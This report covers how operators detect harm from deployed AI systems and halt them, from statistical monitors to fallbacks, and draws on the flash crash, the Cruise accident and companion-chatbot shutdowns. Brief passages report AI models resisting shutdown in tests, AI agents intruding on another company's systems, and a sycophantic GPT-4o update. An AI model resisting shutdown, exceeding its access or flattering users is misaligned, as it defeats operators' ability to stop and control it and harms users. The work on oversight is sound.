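An operator should choose α, the accepted rate of false halts, and β, the accepted rate of missed halts, by how bad each error would be. Setting them at 5% and 10% means halting when the likelihood ratio reaches 18, which raises a 5% prior probability of harm to 49%. But if a missed halt is nine times as bad as a false one, the threshold for halting is a 10% probability of harm, which takes a ratio of only 2.1. The evidence gained by waiting may justify some of that gap, but an operator whose missed halts would be very harmful should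 accept an α much larger than 5%.

Wald's test has two drawbacks for a system in use. It requires the tester to know how often events occur with an acceptable system and with a harmful one, as Podkopaev and Ramdas point out. It also stops once it reaches a verdict, but a system that was acceptable in March may be harmful in June, as hospitals using the sepsis model learned when their patients changed. Letting the test continue doesn't help much. After 100,000 uses with ten events, the average for an acceptable system, the ratio would be so small that about 15 more events in quick succession would only bring it back to 1.

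The cumulative-sum chart, which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, solves this by preventing a long good record from delaying a later alarm. The operator keeps a running score, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and resets it to zero whenever it would turn negative. In the example, the score rises by 1.61 with each serious event and falls by 0.4 for every 1,000 uses. If the alarm level is 3, two events within about 550 uses, or three within about 4,600, set off the alarm, no matter how long the system had run well before. Every acceptable system will eventually cause a false alarm, so operators choose the alarm level by weighing the average time between false alarms against the delay in noticing real harm.

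"Anytime-valid" methods control the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the operator looks and whenever it decides to stop. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, explain one such method as a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the system's rate of harm exceeds a limit ε. After *t* observations the gambler's wealth is

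M*ₜ* = (1 + λ₁(*z*₁ − ε)) × (1 + λ₂(*z*₂ − ε)) × … × (1 + λ*ₜ*(*zₜ* − ε)),

where *z* is the harm in each case, between 0 and 1, and λ is the size of the bet, which the gambler must fix before seeing the outcome. If the rate of harm stays within the limit, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. For δ = 5%, the operator raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20.

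Suppose that the welfare office fully investigates a random sample of applications and looks at those that prove correct. The contract lets the model flag at most 5% of them, so ε = 0.05. With λ = 2, each wrong flag multiplies the wealth by 2.9 and each correct application that the model left alone multiplies it by 0.9. If the true rate is 5%, these effects cancel out on average:

0.05 × 2.9 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 1.

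If the true rate is 15%, the wealth typically reaches 20 after roughly 50 applications. A clerk can check the figure every morning without raising the false-alarm rate. But the guarantee covers only false alarms, and a badly chosen λ can make the test very slow to detect harm.

### Results on deployed models

Podkopaev and Ramdas applied this kind of statistics to help operators tell harmful changes in the data from the many that are harmless. Their method compares a cautiously high estimate of the model's error rate before deployment with a cautiously low estimate of its error rate in use. It raises an alarm only when the low estimate exceeds the high one by more than a tolerance set by the operator. The chance that it ever raises an alarm without a real increase of that size is at most δ.

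One experiment tested a model that reads handwritten digits on images that were blurred, shifted or overlaid with zigzags. Only the shift consistently raised errors by a harmful amount, although it is arguably the mildest change to a human eye. In photographs with artificial fog, only the thickest of three levels was consistently harmful. A monitor that reacted to every visible change would have stopped these models unnecessarily, and human intuition about which changes matter would have been a poor guide.

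The method requires correct answers for at least some cases, and someone usually has to pay for them. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends it to models that keep adjusting themselves during use and to data without known answers. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few true answers with many supplied by another AI model, and uses the true ones to correct that model's bias. Each step of its experiments used one true answer and 15 from the model.

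| Test | Average error passed the limit | Alarm, new method | Alarm, true answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model answering questions | Step 280 | About step 500 | About step 530 |
| Image classifier with growing noise | Step 600 | About step 760 | About step 800 |

In the image test, a method that used no true answers never raised an alarm. The improvement over the older method is modest compared with the delay that remains. In the language-model test, about 3,500 questions passed between the average error crossing the limit and the alarm. The alarm came sooner with a better labelling model, at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 compared with step 509 with the weakest model.

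*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) shows that its method detects larger increases in error sooner, on average. But methods that track the average error since launch, as Podkopaev and Ramdas's does for data that keep changing, can be slow to detect a rise in error after long service. Suppose a model harms 2% of users for 1,000 days and then 12%, and the operator tolerates a rise of five percentage points. The average since launch will not pass 7% for another 1,000 days.

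Starting a new test at regular intervals avoids this. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) does so for models that predict which US homeowners will pay off their mortgages early, using data on 1.3 million loans. Its rule compares tests that began in different months and signals when no single value fits them all. If nothing has changed, the rule runs for an average of at least 20 months before it raises a false alarm.

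Xu also separates errors in the model's predicted total from a weakened link between scores and outcomes. When interest rates fall, many more people refinance, so the predicted total is too low even if the model still ranks borrowers correctly. An alarm for the total prompts recalibration, which means adjusting the predicted level. An alarm for the link prompts a review of the model. In data from 2016 to 2025, the alarm for the total first went off in January 2018, while the main test for a weakened link never did. Separate alarms are more useful to an operator than a general warning, because the operator can often correct a wrong total without halting the system.

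All these guarantees depend on assumptions, and they can fail badly when the assumptions don't hold. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) used an anytime-valid monitor to control automatic corrections to forecasting models, on data that included weather, traffic and electricity use. The monitor raised an alarm in all 135 runs on uncorrupted data, though the guarantee, at a 5% error level, would allow only about seven. On artificial data that met the assumptions, the same code raised an alarm in at most one of 60 runs.

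The monitor relied on the assumption that the order of the scores carried no information. Real forecast errors tend to resemble the ones just before them, and in this set-up consecutive targets also shared 95 of their 96 values. Some of the alarms may have reflected real changes in the weather or traffic. But when Han and Qu ran the complete system on artificial data that contained no change, it raised alarms in all 60 runs, because the system's own corrections disturbed the scores the monitor used.

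The false alarms did damage because each one automatically made the correcting program adapt more aggressively, and during one unusual stretch of weather data, repeated alarms kept it in that state. With one forecasting model, the error peaked at about 12 times the level of the same program without the monitor. An operator should therefore run a monitor for a while on a system known to behave well, count the alarms, and find out what the automatic response does when an alarm is false. Mortgage payments, hospital admissions and chatbot conversations all have patterns over time, so this precaution applies to most real systems.

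### Stopping rules in medicine

Medical researchers have dealt with repeated looks for decades. A large clinical trial usually has an independent monitoring board, which sees the results for each treatment while the trial is running and can recommend stopping it. The board agrees on its boundaries before it sees any data. Two common designs are Stuart Pocock's from 1977, which *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) cites, and one that Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published in 1979. For five evenly spaced looks and an overall error of 5%, a trial stops if the p-value falls below these levels:

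| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.041 |

Pocock's design makes it easier to stop early than the O'Brien–Fleming design, which requires overwhelming evidence at the first look but only slightly more than an ordinary test at the last. The O'Brien–Fleming design suits claims that a new drug works, since an early apparent benefit often shrinks and doctors need a convincing result. It would be a bad model for halting a harmful AI system, because it makes stopping hardest at the start, when stopping would spare the most people. Many trial boards accept weaker evidence to stop a trial for harm than to stop it for benefit. Boards also treat the stopping boundaries as guidance and consider side effects and outside research.

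AI operators may find two features of clinical trials hard to copy. First, a trial ends after a planned number of patients, so its monitoring board can divide the false-alarm risk it accepts among a known number of interim checks. An AI system may run for years, which is a reason to prefer cumulative-sum charts or anytime-valid tests. Second, a trial assigns patients to treatments at random, so the board can compare similar groups. Few AI operators have such a comparison group, and Amsterdam's welfare pilot had none.

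Recent proposals for AI in hospitals would set limits in advance. *High Time for Pathology AI* (Yousef, Attia et al., 2026) recommends separate warning and stop thresholds for software that helps examine tissue samples. Crossing one could lead to an investigation, a supervised update or, when safety is at risk, a temporary suspension. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* (Ngwu, 2026) lists events that could serve as criteria, including a rise in false positives, unacceptable differences between groups of patients and clinically important missed cases. For research on people, *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)* (Eto, Miller et al., 2026) recommends that ethics boards require a monitoring plan that states what researchers will measure, how often, and which results will lead them to change, suspend or end the study.

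None of the three proposes a number for these thresholds. Yousef and colleagues reject universal cut-offs and acknowledge that nobody has formally validated their framework. Leaving the numbers to each hospital is reasonable, since a missed cancer and a delayed report have different consequences. But a hospital that promises only to act on "material deterioration" can argue about what counts as "material" while patients are being harmed.

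The cost formula can supply both thresholds. Suppose an investigation costs a fifth as much as a wrongful halt and would reliably reveal a harmful system. With F = 0.2 and M = 9, the threshold for investigating is 0.2 ÷ 9.2, or about 2.2%. In the earlier example, two events gave a probability of 2.4% before rounding, so the second event would trigger an investigation and the third a halt. This gives the hospital time to investigate before it has to halt the system, and staff will find it easier to report a second event if they know it will not trigger a shutdown.

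### Harm during the wait

Even the best test has to wait for outcomes. A bank may learn of a fraudulent card payment only weeks later, when the customer reads the statement, and some medical outcomes take years. The harm that builds up in the meantime is

rate of harm × volume of use × time.

Suppose the harmful system in the example, with five serious events per 10,000 uses, handles 50,000 uses a day. It causes 25 events a day. If the operator hears of each one at once, the third arrives after about three hours. If news of an event takes 60 days, the number of events before the operator hears of the first is about

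5 ÷ 10,000 × 50,000 × 60 = 1,500.

Limiting the system to 1% of uses until the first outcomes were in would reduce the number of events in the same 60 days to about 15, whereas a better test would make almost no difference here.

Operators often watch early signs instead, such as changes in the model's inputs or scores. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) tested such signs on about 590,000 card transactions, with a simulated delay of 30 to 180 days before it was known whether each one was fraudulent. The signs revealed every simulated change that affected the inputs, but missed the one in which transactions looked the same as before and different ones were fraudulent. No monitor that sees only the inputs can detect that kind of change, and competent fraudsters try to produce it. To detect it, an operator can pay for quick checks of a small random sample, which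 provide the kind of data that Zhang and colleagues' method needs.

### Harm that nobody measures

A threshold also can't respond to a harm nobody has thought to measure. Charting medical costs would not have revealed the health algorithm's bias against Black patients. Operators need some triggers that don't depend on a list of known harms.

A single severe event can be enough to justify a halt if an acceptable system would almost never cause it. If a hospital's dosing software recommends ten times the safe dose, and harmful software is 100 times as likely as acceptable software to do so, one case raises the probability that the software is harmful from 5% to 84%. Severity also raises M in the formula, which lowers the threshold. This trigger works less well for a service with so many users that even an acceptable failure rate produces failures every day, because halting at the first failure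 would keep the service off permanently. For such a service, a single event should start an investigation into whether its cause will recur.

Complaints cover a wider range of harms, but someone has to analyze them together. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that many reporting systems have had little effect because they handle each report separately. By contrast, the US system for reporting vaccine side effects is used to find patterns across reports.

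*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu et al., 2025) turns such patterns into a sequential test, which compares a group's share of the reports with its share of everyone who uses the system or is subject to it. But some groups complain more readily than others. If a group's share of reports is at least β times its share of the population, and its members file at most *b* times as many reports per harm as the average, then its risk of harm is at least β ÷ *b* times the average. With β = 1.75 and *b* = 1.25, that is at least 1.4 times the average. On data about vaccines and mortgage decisions, the test found groups already known to suffer more harm, using a fraction of the data behind the original discoveries.

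The welfare office could use this without measuring its model's errors. People born abroad made up about 11% of its correct applicants but received 300 of the 465 wrong flags. Even if they were half as likely as other people to complain about a wrong flag, they would account for about 48% of the complaints, more than four times their share of correct applicants. Complaints would not reveal harm to a group that never complained, or harm that its victims don't recognise.

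Public conversation can reveal some of what complaints leave out. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Its software groups posts by topic without a preset list, then runs anytime-valid tests for growth in any topic the analyst chooses to follow. Applied to past data, the software would have flagged the growth in posts about using ChatGPT as a therapist on 29 October 2024, about six months before OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update.

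That result relies partly on hindsight. The researchers picked the therapy topic knowing what happened later, and a monitor that relied on the earliest set of topics, from March 2023, would never have raised the alert. Reddit's users are also younger, more often male and better educated than the public. Most importantly, growth in a topic isn't itself harm, and a fifth of the posts about therapy rather than companionship described a positive effect on the writer's life. The alert would have justified an investigation in 2024, such as the search for signs of distress that OpenAI carried out only later, but not a halt.

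The remaining trigger is the judgement of someone who knows the work. Nurses' reports were enough for the University of Michigan to pause its sepsis alerts, whereas OpenAI launched its GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease. The formula suggests such warnings deserve more weight than they usually get. Four of the 23 updates that made the invented developer's testers uneasy were harmful, and that rate of 17% is above the 10% threshold. The operator should ask experts for their opinions separately, because their warnings are not independent if they have already talked to each other.

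Naming the expert and deciding in advance what an objection will trigger prevents the operator from looking for a reason to ignore the objection later. The operator should also record every objection and what became of each system, including those nobody objected to. After enough cases, it will know how much weight the expert's objections deserve.

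## Ways to stop a system, and what a safe stop requires

The table lists the main ways an operator can halt a system, from least to most drastic. The speeds are approximate and apply only when the operator runs the system itself and has prepared the measure beforehand.

| Measure | How fast it acts | What it leaves running | Can the operator undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict outputs or users, for example by blocking answers about drug doses or barring children | Minutes to hours | The system, for all other requests and users | Yes, quickly |
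| Switch off a function, such as the automatic selection of patients | Minutes | All other functions | Yes, quickly |
| Roll back to an earlier version | Minutes to a day | The earlier version, including its faults | Yes, if the operator keeps both versions |
| Pause the whole system | Seconds to hours | Nothing new, but earlier decisions stay in force | Yes |
| Shut the service down | Hours to weeks | Copies and data that others hold | Yes, but slowly once staff and servers have gone |
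| Withdraw the product from the market | Days to months | Copies that customers already have, unless the seller recalls or disables them | Yes, but slowly |
| Delete the model | Minutes for one copy | Other people's copies, and everything the model has already produced | Only by training it again |

An operator can combine these measures, as OpenAI did when it rewrote GPT-4o's instructions before rolling the model back. It can use a narrow measure only if the means for it already exist. When the US order of June 2026 arrived, Anthropic had no way to sort users by nationality. According to a press report that Perez cites, it had 90 minutes to take the public model down, which was too little time to build a way to sort them.

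Deletion is seldom necessary to stop harm, since a model that nobody runs does nothing. Deletion makes sense if someone might steal or restart the model, or if the developer had no right to the data used to train it. But it destroys evidence, because investigators can't rerun a deleted model to find out why it hurt people.

A halt can also miss part of the activity. Perez recounts that in July 2026 the software company Hugging Face detected and stopped an intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI needed four more days to trace it to its own AI agents. Hugging Face had protected itself by blocking the agents, but only OpenAI could switch them off.

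### Safe states and fallbacks

A safe state is a condition in which a stopped system causes no further harm. An escalator is generally safe when it stands still, although a sudden stop can injure riders. Perez contrasts the escalator with process plants, which operators must shut down in sequence, and with railways, where stopping one train affects others. In a chemical plant, for example, the cooling pumps may have to keep running after operators cut off the supply of raw material.

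Switching off a model is therefore not always enough to reach a safe state. Suppose the invented welfare office switches off its model after the flags have stopped 465 payments on correct applications. This prevents new flags, but those 465 people still aren't being paid. The office reaches a safe state only when it has restored their payments, so a plan for a halt has to cover the decisions the system has already made.

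A fallback is whatever does the system's work while it is stopped. It needs enough capacity and adequate quality. If 450 applications arrive each working day and the caseworkers can check 300, a halt of 20 working days leaves 3,000 applications waiting. Delaying a benefit can harm an applicant as much as stopping it. The office could pay new claims provisionally and check them later, accepting some losses from error.

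Some systems can't be stopped safely without a fallback. A hospital can pause its sepsis alerts while nurses watch the patients, but it can't pause ventilator control until a person or another device is ready to keep the patient breathing.

### Cutting the power or stopping under control

For industrial machines, the international standard IEC 60204-1 distinguishes three categories of stop:

- Category 0 cuts the power to the moving parts at once.
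- Category 1 uses the power to bring the machine to rest and then cuts it.
- Category 2 brings the machine to rest and leaves the power on.

Cutting the power at once is often not the safest way to stop a machine. A heavy grinding wheel can keep spinning long after it loses power, whereas a powered brake stops it much sooner. A robot that needs power to grip may drop what it is holding. Leaving the power on after a stop allows a quick restart, but the machine might also move again unexpectedly, and the standard does not accept this as an emergency stop.

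Operators have similar choices with software. If an operator cuts off an AI agent halfway through moving a customer's records, half of them may be in the old database and half in the new one. In a controlled stop, the agent would finish or reverse the current transfer and refuse new work, and the operator would then revoke its access. A system could also stay on without acting, as when a hospital hides a model's alerts from staff but keeps recording them.

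A controlled stop works only if the part that carries it out is sound. In tests, some AI models have resisted being shut down, so a stop should not depend on the system's cooperation. The operator needs a way to cut off power, network connection or access rights from outside the system, even if a gentler method is normally used.

Many operators seem to lack the means to stop a system. Perez had two language models classify reports of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents retained. Among incidents where someone could have stopped the system but nobody did, the missing element was mostly technical if the harm was physical or the system was an agent. For informational, economic and societal harms, it was mostly legal or institutional.

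### A simple controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, is a design for systems that are too complex to check fully but too useful to give up. Engineers run the complex controller alongside a much simpler one that they have checked thoroughly. A monitor tracks a few measured quantities, such as speed and distance, and switches control to the simple controller when one of them crosses a limit.

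The monitor has to switch while the simple controller can still prevent the harm. For a vehicle approaching an obstacle, the distance it needs is

speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate).

At 10 metres per second, with a half-second delay and braking at 5 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 5 + 10 = 15 metres. At 20 metres per second, it is 10 + 40 = 50 metres. A monitor that always switched at 15 metres would switch too late at the higher speed, even if it and the brakes worked perfectly.

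AI companies already use a looser version of this design. According to Perez, classifiers in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. ChatGPT also sends some emotionally sensitive conversations to different models. But nobody can check a language model as thoroughly as a braking rule, and a user's distress is harder to measure than distance. The second model may be safer on average and still be unsafe in the conversation it takes over.

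### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010 US share prices, already down for the day, fell another 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), traced the fall to a selling program that did what its user had set it to do. The program followed fixed rules and was not AI. Most of the following account comes from their findings, which MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarises.

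Investors were already nervous about European government debt that day. By 2:30 pm in New York, the Dow Jones share index was down about 2.5%. Standing offers to buy the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index, had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 a fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall. Press reports identified it as Waddell & Reed. The program set its rate of sale by a single rule, "without regard to price or time":

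contracts to sell per minute = 9% × contracts traded in the previous minute.

The rule works well if heavy trading means many people want to buy. But suppose traders exchange 20,000 contracts in one minute, so the program sells 1,800 in the next. If they then pass the same contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 100,000, the program sells 9,000, although no new buyer has arrived. Something similar happened that afternoon. Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell rapidly and rarely hold much for long.

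| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program began to sell |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who had bought about 3,300 contracts more than they had sold, quickly sold about 2,000; the E-mini fell about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | The same group traded over 27,000 contracts, many of them with each other, but added only about 200 to its holdings; the price fell another 1.7% |
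| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumed, and prices steadied and then rose |
| About 2:51 | The program finished selling |
| 3:08 | The E-mini was back near its level before the drop |

The exchange, CME, had built the pause to interrupt chains of "stop orders", which are standing instructions to trade once the price reaches a certain level. One such sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that the software paused trading if these orders would have moved the E-mini's price by more than six index points. For five seconds traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place, and an auction then set a new starting price. The pause did not switch off the selling program, which kept selling for more than five minutes as prices rose.

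### When everybody stops at once

A second crisis began in individual shares at about 2:45. Many trading firms' systems paused automatically when prices moved too far, so that staff could check whether the data were right. Pausing was a sensible safe state for each firm, but these firms supplied most of the offers to buy and sell. When many of them withdrew together, some shares had almost no buyers left. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) gives the example of Accenture, a consulting company whose shares fell from $39.98 to one cent in about three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later.

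That evening, the exchanges cancelled over 20,000 trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* points out that many other sales at badly depressed prices stood. Some investors therefore kept their losses after the market had recovered.

Regulators responded by coordinating the pauses. From June 2010, if a share in the S&P 500 moved by 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped across all US markets for five minutes. A common pause prevents some firms' orders from trading at absurd prices after other firms have withdrawn. Other operators that share a fallback have a similar problem. If several hospitals stop the same faulty software on the same morning and all call the same agency for extra staff, the agency may not have enough people, even if it could have covered any one of the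 hospitals.

### Disputes over the cause and the pause

In its statement on the regulators' findings, CME Group (2010) disputed the program's role, pointing out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-mini trading. The fund company accounted for less than 5% of sales during the three and a half minutes of steepest decline, and it sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising. CME ran the market and had a reason to defend it, but the regulators also found that the program had sold only about 35,000 of the 75,000 contracts by 2:45.

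The program's low share of trading during the steepest fall doesn't show that it didn't contribute to the fall. It based its trades on 9% of the previous minute's volume, so its share dropped whenever trading sped up. If volume doubles from one minute to the next, 9% of the old volume is 4.5% of the new.

The program had also been selling for nine minutes before the steep fall began, in a market that could absorb little. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the E-mini's short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts during the four days they studied. Between 2:32 and 2:45, longer-term sellers sold about 80,000 contracts net, and longer-term buyers bought about 50,000. Without the program's 35,000, the sellers would have sold about 45,000, fewer than the buyers bought, although some buyers may have come only because the price had fallen.

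Five years later the US government accused another trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash by "spoofing", or placing orders he intended to cancel before they went through. Aldrich and colleagues found it highly unlikely that Sarao's orders caused the crash, because orders so far from the current price had almost no effect on later prices. Their data fitted the regulators' explanation that a large, clumsy sale hit an already weak market. Menkveld and Yueshen put more weight on the links between markets. In *The Flash Crash*, they give suggestive evidence that traders who normally keep prices in line across markets had stopped doing so, which left the seller dependent on the few buyers in its own market.

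The best evidence against the program's settings is an earlier sale by the same company. In that sale, the company combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and it needed more than five hours to sell its first 75,000 contracts, compared with 20 minutes for the same number in May 2010. A minimum price would have acted as a very small halt, since the program would have stopped selling until buyers returned.

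Researchers also disagree about how much the pause contributed to the recovery. The regulators and CME credited it with giving buyers time to return. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that, shortly afterwards, price reports for a large share fund began to carry a label marking them as late, because their growing delay had reached 90 seconds. Traders may have returned because they could trust their data again. The researchers called this finding preliminary and allowed that the pause might have been necessary for the recovery but not sufficient. Nobody can rerun the afternoon without the pause, so its timing is good but not conclusive evidence that it worked. Five seconds without trading would have done little harm even if the pause had achieved nothing.

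### The Cruise accident

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman in San Francisco was crossing a road against the signal when a human driver hit her and fled. The impact threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked too late, hit her at 18.6 miles per hour and ran over her. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the next few seconds from an investigation that Cruise commissioned.

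The taxi stopped 1.78 seconds after it hit the woman. About a twentieth of a second later it started moving again to pull out of the traffic, with her trapped underneath. It dragged her 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. Her body made a wheel spin, and the software responded to the wheel slip by gradually stopping the car, without recognising that anyone was there. Had the wheel not slipped, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

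In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), Cruise explained that the car's software chose a response according to the type of collision. In many cases the car would leave the traffic lane, and in others it would stay where it was. The software had lost track of the woman and wrongly classed the frontal collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over, as programmed for that type of collision. According to Koopman, the investigators found no failure of hardware or software in the narrow sense.

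Manufacturers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a driverless car should reach when it can't continue its trip. Koopman warns that the term overstates how safe the car is, because the car only has to make a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not one that minimizes it. A car at the kerb is usually safer than one in a traffic lane, but getting there can be dangerous.

San Francisco's emergency services had complained dozens of times about driverless taxis that blocked streets or disrupted their work. Koopman's *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests that this criticism may have led Cruise to design its cars to pull over immediately, though the investigation did not establish Cruise's reason.

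If a car may have hit a person, it should stay put until somebody has looked, at least on a city street. Waiting unnecessarily blocks a lane for a few minutes, and the car can still pull over later, but moving too soon may kill someone. The balance may be different on a motorway, where another vehicle could hit the stationary car at high speed. Koopman recommends waiting for remote confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian. Cruise had remote staff in Arizona, but they connected only when the car was already pulling over, too late to prevent the dragging.

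Cruise kept its fleet running after the accident and cited its overall safety record. Over three weeks, it estimated that the fault could recur and cause one collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, after learning that the company had not drawn attention to the dragging. Two days later, Cruise paused all its driverless cars.

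Cruise could have imposed a narrower halt sooner by disabling the automatic pull-over after any collision that might have involved a person, and having the cars wait for remote staff while its engineers investigated. More cars would have blocked traffic, but the company could have accepted that without a precise estimate of the risk. Cruise's eventual recall, which covered 950 units, made a similar change. With the new software, the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. NHTSA (2023) described the hazard as additional movement after a crash.

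### People who depend on the system

Stopping a chatbot prevents it from giving bad advice, but can also hurt people who use it as a friend or partner. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) examines what happened when the company behind Replika, a companion app, switched off a single function.

In February 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data because of reports that children could access sexual content. Replika tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. When users tried to continue the role-play, the chatbot replied "let's change the subject". Some users described heartbreak, and moderators of a Reddit forum posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. About seven weeks after the order, the company let people who had signed up before February restore the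 old version.

De Freitas and colleagues found signs of mourning and worse mental health after the change. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* reports that negative posts remained more common for close to a month, and that surveyed users who felt their companion had become someone else mourned more. The surveyed users came from Reddit forums about Replika, and De Freitas and colleagues do not claim that these users represent the public. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) reports a later comparison, which found that negative posts, talk of loss and requests to restore the old version were also more common after the launch of GPT-5.

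Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest evidence in *Disrupted Companionship*. They collected 30 cases from February 2023 to May 2026 in which a company changed, restricted or ended a chatbot or robot that people used for companionship. Safety or legal rules were a reason in 15 cases. The companion disappeared in 11 cases, and in most of the others the company changed the model or restricted what users could do. For 19 cases, they analysed about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before the change to 14 days after it, and used other forums to account for general shifts in mood.

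Expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts rose immediately, and language about grief became more agitated. Reactions were worse on several indicators when users lost something that had sustained the relationship, and when the company gave them no practical help with the change. All five cases in which a company narrowed what users could discuss counted as a serious interruption of the relationship, even though the chatbot stayed available. A measure near the top of the table can therefore affect users drastically.

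These results probably overstate the harm of an ordinary change. Do and colleagues included a case only if users had lost access completely or there was a documented negative reaction. The study also measured language in whole forums, where upset users may have posted more, and did not follow anyone's health. It is still good evidence that some halts cause distress, and *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* describes such distress as an expected response when a mental health service disappears suddenly.

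A company may still need to stop a dangerous companion chatbot. Character.AI, a popular companion service, barred under-18s from open-ended chats after a 14-year-old user died by suicide and the company came under legal pressure. The same young people may be at risk from both the chatbot and its sudden loss, so how a company stops it matters. Character.AI first limited their open-ended chats to two hours a day, then ended them.

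Advance notice probably helps too. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which a warning reduced people's sense of loss when an AI interaction ended. *After the lights go out* describes how a warning also gives users time to save their conversations and plan a move. But saved data may not be enough. In *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026), users who had transferred a companion to another service questioned whether it was still the same one. Of the 30 company changes that Do and colleagues examined, 20 came without adequate notice and 22 without practical help.

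If a chatbot is encouraging users to harm themselves, though, giving a month's notice lets the harm continue for another month. The company can block the dangerous conversations at once and wind down the rest more slowly, with a clear explanation and a route to human help. If it can't separate the two, it should immediately stop the chatbot and provide the help.

### Preparing the fallback in advance

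One AI policy proposal would require providers of widely used AI services to build and test a fallback before they need it. If a company found its newest model unsafe, it could send customers' requests to an older or weaker model, using instructions already adapted to that model. For some tasks, the fallback might be ordinary software or trained staff.

A good fallback also makes it rational to stop sooner, on weaker evidence, because a wrongful halt then harms users less. If a missed halt is nine times as bad as a wrongful one, the cost rule sets the threshold at a 10% probability of harm. A fallback that makes a wrongful halt half as bad lowers the threshold to 0.5 ÷ 9.5, or about 5%.

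The main objection to keeping a backup system is expense, because spare computers sit idle and employees have to maintain a system that earns nothing. A sensible rule would therefore depend on how long people can manage without the service. Students can wait a day for an AI tutor, which is too long for a hospital to go without a system that controls medication.

An older model may also share the fault, as OpenAI found when it rolled GPT-4o back to a version that still flattered users. And the longer customers build their work around a new model, the less useful its predecessor becomes to them. Human fallbacks also get worse with disuse. If the welfare office's caseworkers have not screened an application for two years, they will be slow and out of practice when the model stops. The office could have them screen a random tenth of each week's applications without the model, to keep them in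 practice and to measure how many applications they could handle during a halt.

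## Whether people can override a system in time

Stopping an AI system or overriding one of its decisions prevents harm only if somebody does it in time. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow both, but people who have the power to intervene often don't.

### What an override needs

Suppose the invented welfare office asks a caseworker to confirm each flag before it stops a payment. When the model flags a correct application, the caseworker will save the payment only if all of the following hold:

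- The caseworker notices that the flag may be wrong.
- They understand the case well enough to tell that it is.
- They have time to work this out before the payment stops.
- The office's rules permit them to reject the flag.
- They don't expect punishment for it, for example in a performance review that counts rejected flags as mistakes.

If each of the five conditions has a 90% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones do, the chance of a successful override is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If caseworkers notice only 20% of wrong flags, they can override at most 20% of them, however much the other four conditions improve.

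People can fail to stop even a simple machine in time. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 on an escalator near Boston, which involved no AI. A man fell at the bottom, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. For more than 20 minutes, riders walked past him and a marked stop button that any of them could have pressed. Two riders pulled at him briefly and moved on. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. The riders had time and permission to stop it, but apparently none of them connected the emergency with the button or thought that pressing it was up to them. The operator of an AI system can reduce this risk by making one named person responsible for stopping it and having that person practise.

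### What an override is worth

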